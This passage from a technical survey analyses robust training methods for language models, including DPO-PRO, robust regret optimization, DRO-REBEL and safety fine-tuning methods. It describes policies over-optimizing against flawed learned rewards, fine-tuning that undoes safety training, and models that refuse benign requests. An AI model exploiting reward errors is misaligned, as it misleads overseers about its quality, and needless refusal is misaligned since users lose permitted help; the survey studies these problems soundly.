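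Luo and colleagues estimate a separate reliability for each comparison. A reliability of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the reliability at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. In tests with 10 to 30% of labels flipped, the win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) likewise allows for pairs with no real preference to learn, where neither label is correct.

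Methods that reverse labels may reverse correct ones, a risk that Dr. DPO doesn't carry. Luo and colleagues start from an ordinary DPO model, and their guarantee assumes that this model already tends to favor the correct response. If the model hasn't learned what a minority group wants, the group's correct labels look flipped, and the method may train on their opposites.

### Robustness only in the preference probability

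Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, let the adversary change how strongly people prefer one response, but not the prompts or the responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate $q$ of the share of judges who prefer the first response, for example from several votes, repeated queries to an AI judge or the scores of a reward model. The adversary may choose any share $p$ with $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q)$, a chi-squared limit. The loss is linear in $p$, so the adversary goes as far as it can against the model's current preference. If the model favors the first response, the worst case is

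$$\hat p = \max\left(0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\right)$$

and if it favors the second, the adversary raises $q$ by the same amount, up to 1. Training then uses the ordinary loss with $\hat p$ in place of $q$, at almost no extra computing cost.

At $\rho = 0.1$, a 95% majority becomes 88%, which lowers the best margin from 2.94 to 2.00. A 70% majority becomes 56%, which lowers it from 0.85 to 0.22. Any majority below about 65% gives a margin of zero. The method therefore reduces the margin proportionally more when the judges are more divided, whereas the label-flip penalty treats every label the same.

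With a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the adversary can't change it and DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first. At positive margins, DPO-PRO is then again equivalent to label smoothing, but at a higher rate. For example, with $\rho = 0.1$, a 5% smoothing rate has the effect of a 12% rate.

The argument for the narrow uncertainty set is that wider ones are too conservative. An adversary that controls the whole dataset can put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, and protecting against them slows learning on the data that matter. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses themselves, so uncertainty about these shrinks as the dataset grows, but human inconsistency remains.

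The first part of the argument is right in the sense that, at the same chi-squared radius, the wider set's worst case is at least as bad as DPO-PRO's, because the wider set contains every distribution that DPO-PRO protects against. But a developer can shrink the wider set by choosing a smaller radius. The second part assumes that users will send prompts like those in the dataset, and DPO-PRO offers no protection if they don't.

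### What DPO-PRO's experiments measure

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with preference shares computed from a reward model's scores. To add noise, they mixed each share $q^*$ with its opposite, so that the training share was $(1-\alpha)\,q^* + \alpha\,(1-q^*)$. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o mini:

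| Training | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 / 43.77 | 28.23 / 36.19 | 21.77 / 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 / 44.85 | 29.14 / 38.84 | 21.36 / 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 / 43.24 | 27.76 / 35.17 | 22.02 / 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 / 41.71 | 27.70 / 33.33 | 23.21 / 28.98 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 / 40.33 | 27.04 / 33.54 | 24.06 / 27.97 |

Without noise, the DPO-PRO versions with the two smaller radii score highest according to the reward model, but Dr. DPO scores highest according to GPT-4o mini. At $\alpha = 0.3$, both baselines beat every version of DPO-PRO on both measures, although the paper's text reports that DPO-PRO leads on the reward-based measures at all noise levels.

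DPO-PRO leads clearly only at $\alpha = 0.6$, where the noise has reversed the preferences in the data. The training share is $0.6 - 0.2\,q^*$, so it always lies between 40% and 60% and favors the worse response on every pair. With $\rho = 0.1$, DPO-PRO's best margin is zero for any share between 35% and 65%, so at its optimum it learns nothing from the comparisons. That is better than learning from reversed labels, which explains why DPO-PRO wins and why Dr. DPO, which magnifies the majority preference, has the lowest win rates. The tables don't include the model before preference training, which might have done as well as DPO-PRO.

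Their second task comes from a maternal health program in India run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. A language model turns a goal, such as prioritizing young and elderly mothers, into a reward function for allocating a limited number of phone calls from health workers. An AI judge compared the outcomes of each pair of reward functions ten times, and the preference shares came from these judgments. Without added noise, the win rates were 55.0% for DPO, 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the order reversed, with 45.0% for DPO, 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 63.9% for DPO-PRO.

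In the paper's examples, DPO-PRO's rewards were narrower than ordinary DPO's. When the goal was to favor midday calls, DPO-PRO rewarded only the slot from 12:30 to 3:00, while ordinary DPO also rewarded 10:30 to 12:30. This narrowness could help when the labels are unreliable, but it doesn't explain why DPO-PRO scored 29 points higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. The paper reports no error bars for this task, so the size of DPO-PRO's advantage under noise is uncertain.

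## Robustness when a policy is optimized against a learned reward

In the second stage of RLHF, training itself causes a distribution shift. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Searching through more responses tends to find larger errors, even if the reward model doesn't change. Suppose a policy generates 16 equally good responses, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The top score exceeds the true quality by 1.77 on average. With 1,000 responses, the average excess is 3.24.

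Wang, Liu and Blanchet measured the resulting over-optimization in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, against a reward model with 184 million parameters. A larger reward model, which they call "gold", stood in for true quality. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. Some runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

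With GRPO, the gold score peaked at 1.27 above its starting value, when the policy's KL divergence from the initial model had reached 38.8. By then the training reward had risen by 2.80, but the two reward models use different scales, so the gap between these gains means little by itself. The evidence of over-optimization is that the training reward kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold scores of several methods flattened or fell.

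### Uncertain data and uncertain rewards

The uncertainty sets in earlier sections mostly describe which prompts, comparisons or labels might appear. This section concerns uncertainty about the score each response deserves. An adversary that reweights prompts, as in the robust PPO of Mandal and colleagues, does not change those scores, so an overrated response stays overrated. Guarding against this error requires an uncertainty set that contains different reward functions. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, build such a set for DPO and show that it contains the true reward with high probability.

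The ordinary remedy, the KL penalty, already protects against reward errors. Let $h$ be the size of the reward model's error on a response. For any $\lambda > 0$, a standard inequality that Wang and colleagues use bounds the average error on the policy's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda h}\right]\right]$$

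Subtracting the whole bound from the average learned reward gives a lower bound on the true reward. Because the last term of the original bound doesn't depend on the trained policy, maximizing this lower bound is the same as maximizing the usual RLHF objective with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A new robust method should therefore have to beat a KL penalty with a well-chosen $\beta$, since beating a run with no penalty shows much less.

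### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Suppose two reward functions both fit the preference data, and the policy must choose between a safe response S and a riskier response C. A response's regret under a reward function is how much less reward it gets than the best response under that function.

| Response | First reward function | Second reward function | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
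| S | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Maximizing the worst-case value selects S, which gives up 6 points under the first reward function to avoid losing 1 under the second. Minimizing the worst-case regret selects C, but this rule still guards against large losses. If C were worth −100 under the second function, its largest regret would be 104, and both rules would select S.

Regret has a further advantage with preference data, which determine only the differences between scores. Adding 7 to both scores under the second reward function changes no predicted preference, but S would then score 4 under the first function and 11 under the second, while C would score 10 under both. The worst-case value rule would switch to C. The regrets would stay the same, because they depend only on differences.

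But regret depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Suppose a third response is worth 0 under the first function and 12 under the second. The largest regrets become 8 for S, 9 for C and 10 for the new response, so adding a response that the rule doesn't select makes it switch from C to S. For a language model, the alternatives include every text it could write, and the result depends on which of these texts get a very high reward under some function in the uncertainty set.

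A policy can also randomize between responses. In the original example, a policy that writes C six times out of seven and S otherwise has an expected regret of 6/7 under either reward function, which is lower than the worst-case regret of always writing C or always writing S. Mixing does not improve the worst-case value, so a policy chosen by the worst-case value rule still writes S every time.

### How robust regret optimization works

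*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) proposed minimizing worst-case regret as a general remedy for DRO, which tends to produce overly conservative decisions. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF. They measure Wasserstein distance between distributions over reward functions, so the adversary changes the scores rather than the text. They prove that only the average reward function matters, so the uncertainty set for each prompt simplifies to every list of scores $s$ whose total absolute difference from the learned scores $\hat r$ is at most $\rho$.

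If the policy writes response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, an adversary that attacks value does best by lowering the score of the most likely response. The worst-case value is

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \rho \max_i \pi_i$$

An adversary that attacks regret can instead do its worst by raising the score of one response that the policy writes too rarely. The worst-case regret is

$$\rho + \max_i\left(\hat r_i - \rho\, \pi_i\right) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i$$

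For three possible responses with learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, the two rules give these probabilities, in percent:

| Radius ρ | Best worst-case value | Best worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| 20 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 40 / 35 / 25 |

At $\rho = 2$, the value rule splits its probability evenly between the top two responses regardless of which scored higher, while the regret rule keeps most of the probability on the first. This difference is central to the paper's argument that earlier worst-case methods are too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong, the regret rule's policy is at least as good as the value rule's at the same radius.

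The theorem doesn't favor the regret rule over ordinary training, though. If the ranking is correct, the best policy always gives the top-ranked response, and maximizing the learned reward produces that policy without any adversary. The regret rule can do better only when the ranking is wrong somewhere.

A reward model can misrank responses by overrating a poor one or underrating a good one. Worst-case value guards only against overrating, so a method that uses it can end up avoiding good responses that have little data. Worst-case regret also accounts for underrating, and in this uncertainty set one of the adversary's best attacks is always to choose a true reward under which a rival response was underrated. Over-optimization comes mainly from overrated responses, and the regret rule protects against them by spreading probability over several responses.

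### From the formula to an algorithm

Nobody can list every response to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues work with 16 sampled responses at a time. Their only change to GRPO is a bonus added to the reward. A "hard" version rescales the 16 probabilities to sum to one, then gives the whole bonus to the response with the largest $\hat r - \rho\pi$. A "soft" version divides the bonus smoothly among the responses. Both favor high-scoring responses that the policy rarely generates.

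The best-performing version also increases the radius in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, because the reward model is expected to become less reliable as the policy moves away from that model. The same reasoning justifies the KL penalty, but the penalty discourages the policy from moving, while a growing radius lets it move and makes it spread its probability more evenly.

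Taken literally, the soft formula would nearly reduce to ordinary GRPO when the responses in a group differ much in length. If each token halves a response's probability, a 120-token response is about $10^{18}$ times less likely than a 60-token one. The soft bonus for every response in the group is roughly proportional to the smallest of the rescaled probabilities, so it would almost vanish. Wang and colleagues have released their code, and the size of the bonuses in practice is worth checking.

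### Results against GRPO, PPO and DRO

The table gives the highest gold score that each method reached during 300 updates, as a gain over the initial model, averaged over five seeds. It also gives the KL divergence at that point.

| Method | Peak gold score | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Worst-case value (DRO) | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 29.1 |
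| Worst-case regret, soft bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 32.5 |

The best regret method beat GRPO by 0.16, or 13%. No run used a KL penalty, the usual remedy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would beat one. Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only limits how far the policy can exploit a faulty reward, while their correction improves the reward itself. That is a reason to expect a gain over a tuned penalty.

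Taking each method's peak gold score amounts to early stopping, which also limits how far the policy moves. But it relies on the gold model to choose the stopping point, and it ignores everything after the peak, so a method that mainly prevents the later decline gets no credit for doing so. This may be why the hard-bonus version and all the other published remedies tested scored below plain GRPO.

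The tuning was also unequal. Wang and colleagues used the gold model to compare 20 combinations of settings for the winning version, and further settings for its variants, but they describe no similar search for GRPO or PPO. The radius growth rate they selected was the largest they tried, so a larger one might do better.

The low DRO score is weak evidence against optimizing worst-case value. DRO with a radius of zero is GRPO, so a search over radii that included zero would have found a score of about 1.27. The result shows that the chosen radius was much too large for DRO. Giving both methods the same radius doesn't make them equally cautious.

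The benefit of the robust method depended on the quality of the reward model. The small reward model agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, and the differences between methods were larger at that stage. With a bigger reward model that agreed on 95.2%, ordinary and robust methods gave similar results. A developer who can get better preference data may therefore need the robust method less.

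### Pessimism without an adversary over data

$\chi$PO is an alternative to DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Sahu and Wells describe it as a way to apply pessimism and avoid over-optimization. Although its name suggests chi-squared DRO, it doesn't reweight the training data. It penalizes the policy for making responses much more likely than they were under the reference policy. Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. With equal coefficients on the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence, setting the derivative of the objective to zero changes the implicit reward in DPO from the first expression to the second, up to a constant for each prompt:

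$$\beta \log z \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \beta\,(z + \log z)$$

The added $z$ makes a large difference for rare responses. Suppose the reference policy writes a bad response once in a million times, the reward model overrates it by 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy makes this response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely and writes it about 2% of the time. With the chi-squared term, the response becomes only about 9 times more likely, so $\chi$PO protects well against overrated responses. The same limit applies to rare responses that are excellent, which makes it harder to discover good responses that the reference policy seldom writes.

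Another approach is to use several reward models. Reward distillation trains a policy so that its implicit rewards match the scores of an explicit reward model, and a pessimistic version uses a family of reward models instead of one. This can help when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same comparisons to overrate long answers, taking the worst case over the family won't reveal the error.

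Wang and colleagues tested a related approach that trains the policy on the combined scores of five reward models. Using the average gave a peak gold score of 0.94, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models raised it to 1.00. Both results are below GRPO's 1.27, but this may be because the five models were weaker. They were small encoders of other kinds, not copies of the reward model that GRPO used.

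### Robust regression on reward differences

Sahu and Wells call their method DRO-REBEL. It builds on REBEL, an algorithm that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated regression. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. REBEL then changes the policy so that the change in the responses' log-odds matches the difference in reward, using the loss

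$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

A small step size $\eta$ keeps each round's policy close to the previous one. DRO-REBEL takes the worst case of the REBEL loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set of data distributions.

The loss measures how closely the policy fits the learned reward, even where that reward is a poor measure of quality. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a pair by 5 points. A policy that reproduces this error perfectly has zero loss on the pair, so a KL or chi-squared adversary can't raise the expected loss by giving the pair more weight. If the policy can fit every reward difference, all the losses are zero and these robust versions become identical to REBEL. They therefore guard against fitting some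 pairs worse than others, which is a different problem from over-optimization.

Sahu and Wells included REBEL and its robust versions in the HH-RLHF test that they used for WDPO and KLDPO. These are the scores, in percent:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| KL REBEL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

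The chi-squared version leads REBEL by 3.5 and 3.0 points. If the margins are standard errors, each lead is a little under two standard errors of the difference. All six comparisons favor the robust versions, so there is probably some benefit. But the score depends only on the log-probabilities of existing responses. Nobody judged the text the policies wrote, so the test can't detect over-optimization.

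The other two tests can't detect a policy that exploits the reward model's errors either, because the same model supplied the rewards for training and testing. In the emotion test, chi-squared REBEL kept a high reward as the target moved from fear toward anger, while ordinary REBEL and DPO declined along a straight line. When the test reward is a weighted average of the anger and fear scores, any fixed policy's reward must follow a straight line, because its average scores don't depend on the weights. The slope measures only the difference between those two averages.

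The comparison with DPO also doesn't separate the effect of robustness from the effect of staying closer to the reference policy. In the emotion test, Sahu and Wells used $\beta = 0.1$ for every DPO method and ran REBEL for 40 rounds with $\eta = 0.01$. If each round fit the rewards exactly, REBEL's final policy would be the one that a KL penalty with $\beta = 2.5$ selects. Training probably didn't reach either optimum, but these settings don't provide a tuned KL baseline.

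### Robust weights on parts of a response

Jin and colleagues also keep the reward fixed. They add robust weights to RTO, the token-level version of PPO. The next table gives more of their mathematics results with Llama3-8B, including runs that added the same weights to ordinary PPO. They treat GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, as the test closest to the training data. The other tests involve a larger distribution shift.

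| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| PPO with chi-squared weights | 77.4 | – | 14.2 | 26.8 |
| PPO with KL weights | 77.0 | – | 15.8 | 25.8 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| RTO with chi-squared weights | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 |
| RTO with KL weights | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 |

The improvements don't grow with the distribution shift. With chi-squared weights, RTO gained 5.5 points on GSM8K but only 0.8 on its Spanish translation. Adding the weights to PPO raised GSM8K accuracy by about 4 points and lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 1 to 3. On GPQA, which has four answer options, every method scored close to chance.

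The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 is the best evidence for the method because those problems are much harder than GSM8K's. Weighting whole responses instead of spans gave only 18.6%, so most of the gain depended on dividing responses into spans. Jin and colleagues ran each configuration with a single seed, and the gain amounts to 22 of the 500 problems.

They also trained and tested on GSM8K to see whether the weights do harm without a shift. RTO scored 80.2%, the KL version 80.1% and the chi-squared version 79.8%, so the weights did negligible harm. This fits the idea that the weights help only under shift, but that idea is hard to reconcile with the 5.5-point gain on GSM8K after training on the more varied mathematics data.

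The robust runs started with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005, while RTO and PPO started with 0.01. The robust runs also collected 512 responses per round, against 256 for RTO. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the initial model, which can help when the reward is informative, so some of the robust runs' gain may come from the weaker penalty. Running RTO with the robust runs' settings would separate the effect of the settings from that of the robust method. None of these tests of robust regret optimization, DRO-REBEL and token-level DRO includes a KL penalty tuned as carefully as the robust method.

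### Reasoning tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check each answer, there is no learned reward to exploit, though a policy may still find flaws in the checker. Robust training then has the narrower purpose of keeping easy problems from dominating the updates. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO to this case. They don't need group labels because they sort problems by how often the current model solves them within eight attempts. Problems change groups as the model improves, but only when their success rate passes a group boundary by some margin, so random variation doesn't keep moving them back and forth.

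They test two adversaries separately. One increases the weight of groups whose average loss has recently been high. It uses the average rather than the total so that groups don't gain weight just for being large. The other keeps the weights equal and sets how many responses the model writes for each problem, with the overall average fixed.

The second adversary can help on problems where a larger weight has no effect. GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses, so a problem gives no signal when all the responses are right or all are wrong. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, four responses include both a success and a failure only 19% of the time. Otherwise the problem's update is zero, whatever its weight. With 16 responses, the chance of getting both rises to 56%.

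On a set of about 14,100 problems, Panaganti and colleagues compared both methods with GRPO, which used four responses per problem. The score is the share of test problems that the model solves at least once in eight attempts. The table shows the relative improvement over GRPO:

| Model | Robust weights | Robust allocation of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 10.6% |
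| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 9.2% |

These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 44% would count as 10%. Measuring success over eight attempts also favors varied answers, so users who see only one answer may benefit less. Still, the gains are similar in size for all three models, and they can't come from errors in the reward, as they could with a learned reward.

The weights moved toward groups of intermediate difficulty, where the model had more to learn, and didn't settle on the most extreme group, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from protecting the worst-off group. The loss that controls these weights, as the paper defines it, also isn't a failure rate. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each problem, so at the start of an update the reward part of the loss averages to zero for easy and hard problems alike, leaving only a KL penalty. The first adversary may therefore be closer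 to an adaptive curriculum than to a worst-case guarantee, and a simple rule that favors problems of medium difficulty would be a good baseline for it.

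## Safety fine-tuning

Safety looks like the best case for worst-case training. Harmful responses are rare, a single one can be costly, and attackers look for the requests on which a model fails. A good average can hide all this. Suppose 1% of a dataset concerns one harm category, such as scams aimed at the elderly, and a developer can choose between two models:

| | Failures in that category | Failures elsewhere | Average, category at 1% | Average, category at 30% |
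|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| Model B | 5% | 1% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

ERM selects model A, which fails on half the requests in the category. If attackers notice and send enough of these requests to make up 30% of traffic, model A fails almost seven times as often as model B.

The opposite danger is over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as denying a request that sounds harmful but is benign. A model can minimize an objective that measures only harm by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Worst-case training can push a model further toward refusing everything if the uncertainty set contains only harmful requests.

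Few studies seem to compare a formal DRO loss with ERM on safety data. In Mandal and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's Safety score didn't change at the best radius. Most of the other evidence comes from methods that account for the worst case through constraints, tail averages or altered prompts.

### Groups of safety examples

Harm categories and languages are natural groups for group DRO. With languages as groups, a model's safe answers in English couldn't make up for unsafe ones in Zulu.

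The nearest experiment groups examples by how easily a model forgets them. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, consider a company that trains a model to respond safely and then lets customers fine-tune it. Customers' data can undo the safety training, even when the data are harmless. In a trial run, the researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. Any safety example on which the model switched to a harmful response went into a "vulnerable" group. They then repeated the safety training with group DRO on the objective

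$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_g(\theta) + \lambda\, L_g(\theta + \epsilon_g)$$

where $\epsilon_g$ is a small change to the parameters that raises group $g$'s loss as much as possible. It stands in for the customer's fine-tuning. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training.

The test measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Llama model responded harmfully after customers had fine-tuned it on data that were 10% harmful. Averaged over four customer tasks, the rate was 34.5% with ordinary safety training and 24.8% with the robust method. Accuracy on the customers' tasks hardly changed (56.2% and 56.8%), but the robust training took about 1.5 times as much computation. Using groups found on one Llama model also reduced a Qwen model's harmful rate, from 33.1% to 22.1%.

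On one of the tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the paper varies the method:

| Safety training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% |
| Robust method without groups | 26.4% |
| Sampling by inverse group size | 28.6% |
| Sampling only the vulnerable group | 29.3% |
| Full robust method | 20.0% |
| Full method, 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.1% |

About half of the improvement remains without groups, presumably because of the perturbed parameters. The other half comes from the adversary's choice of group, which clearly beats balanced sampling here, but balancing did almost as well in most of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' image and text results. The table has no error bars, but the sampling error from using 1,000 test instructions is only about 1.4 points.

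Chen, Han and colleagues measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not over-refusal. A developer who uses group DRO for safety could add harmless requests that sound harmful as a separate group. Refusing them would then raise that group's loss, and the adversary would give the group more weight. This works only if the model can tell these requests from harmful ones. If it can't, group DRO pushes the model toward indifference between answering and refusing, as it does for any two groups that require opposite responses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that, in safety training generally, models have to learn to resolve ambiguity, which means considering the unsafe reading of a request without letting it determine the answer.

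### A penalty for each harmful response

Safe RLHF (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that this gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and adds a probabilistic one.

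A model can meet the limit and still be unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts, where a positive cost means that the response is harmful. If the responses cost −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although one of the two responses is harmful. They call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, counts only the positive costs:

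$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the example, the average positive cost is 2.5, and making the safe response safer doesn't reduce it. The penalty weight $\lambda$ keeps growing, up to a cap, as long as the policy produces harmful responses.

| Base model and training | Change in helpfulness reward | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
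|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO improves safety on both models without lowering the helpfulness reward. But its average cost is also lower, much lower on the Llama model, so part of the gain may come from optimizing more strongly for safety overall. Comparing RePO with a Safe RLHF run that has a stricter limit on average cost would show how much. The main results also omit how often the models refuse harmless requests.

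*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that enforcing safety on every sample requires a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, which leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". It therefore penalizes the average cost, and only when that average exceeds the limit, so its penalty in the two-prompt example would be zero.

The objection is sound against a literal maximum, where a single response that the cost model misjudges could control training. It has less force against RePO in practice, because with a capped $\lambda$ each violation counts in proportion to its size and frequency. For any fixed $\lambda$, the objective is an ordinary average with a different cost function. A developer can therefore get much of this protection by changing the quantity being averaged, without an adversary over the data.

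### Averaging over the worst responses

Tail-risk methods maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the reward, where the level $\alpha$ is the share of worst responses that it averages over:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\right], \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - G,\, 0)\right]\right\}$$

Here $G$ is the reward of a response to prompt $x$ after the KL penalty, and the best $\eta$ is the cutoff between the worst $\alpha$ share of responses and the rest. This is a form of DRO in which the adversary can multiply any response's probability by at most $1/\alpha$.

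The CVaR level $\alpha$, the fraction of worst responses that the objective averages over, has to match how rare the failures are. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a reward of −10 and all the others have a reward of 5. The ordinary average is 4.985. CVaR is 4.85 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so the failure barely lowers the objective, but it is −10 at $\alpha = 0.001$.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) used CVaR to fine-tune GPT-2 and a 6-billion-parameter model to complete film reviews positively or comments without toxicity. Training began with full batches and gradually dropped the better responses, so that the models could first learn what a good response looks like. The method did better than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative and toxic prompts. The cutoff for dropping responses applies to a whole batch, so it selects difficult prompts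 as well as bad responses.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained this earlier method at several levels. Each table cell gives the score of a policy trained on the worst 10% of responses, then the score of one trained on the worst 90%. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Average over worst 20% | Average over worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 8.48 / 5.57 | 9.14 / 8.74 |
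| Positive film reviews | 0.66 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity | −0.105 / −0.292 | −0.086 / −0.094 |

Training on the tail improved tail scores on all three tasks. It lowered the near-average score on film reviews by 0.10, though the standard deviations there are about 0.25. On the other two tasks, the tail-trained policy also scored higher on the near-average measure. That measure is close to what the other policy was trained to maximize, so the other policy had probably not reached its optimum. The model had only 70 million parameters, and the same kind of automatic judge supplied both the rewards and the scores. Bland or evasive text could score well on harm and toxicity.

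Liu and colleagues then trained a single policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input. On the harm task, it scored within 0.04 of separately trained policies at four values of $\alpha$ not used in its training. It needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time. A developer could use such a policy with a low $\alpha$ for medical advice and a high one for creative writing, instead of fixing the degree of caution before training.

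Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, their constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\left(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\; 0\right) dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights $w$ determine which quantiles matter. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a CVaR version. With equal weights, improvements at some quantiles can still make up for increases at others, because quantiles that get worse count as zero. If costs fall by 12 for 90% of responses and rise by 20 for the worst 10%, the left side is 10.8, which meets the paper's limit of 10. The guarantee of lower risk holds in full only when no quantile gets worse.

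The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds and gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit on average cost. They then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful.

| Training | Safe responses, familiar prompts | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
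| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| Power weights | 96% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |

The CVaR version reduced the highest costs, but its average cost was slightly worse than Safe RLHF's and it scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. Its 3.7-point lead on HarmBench is well within the variation between seeds. The version with power weights, which rise smoothly toward the highest costs, matched Safe RLHF's helpfulness and led it by 9.7 points on HarmBench, a large gap next to standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.7 points. However, HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused too much would also do well on it.

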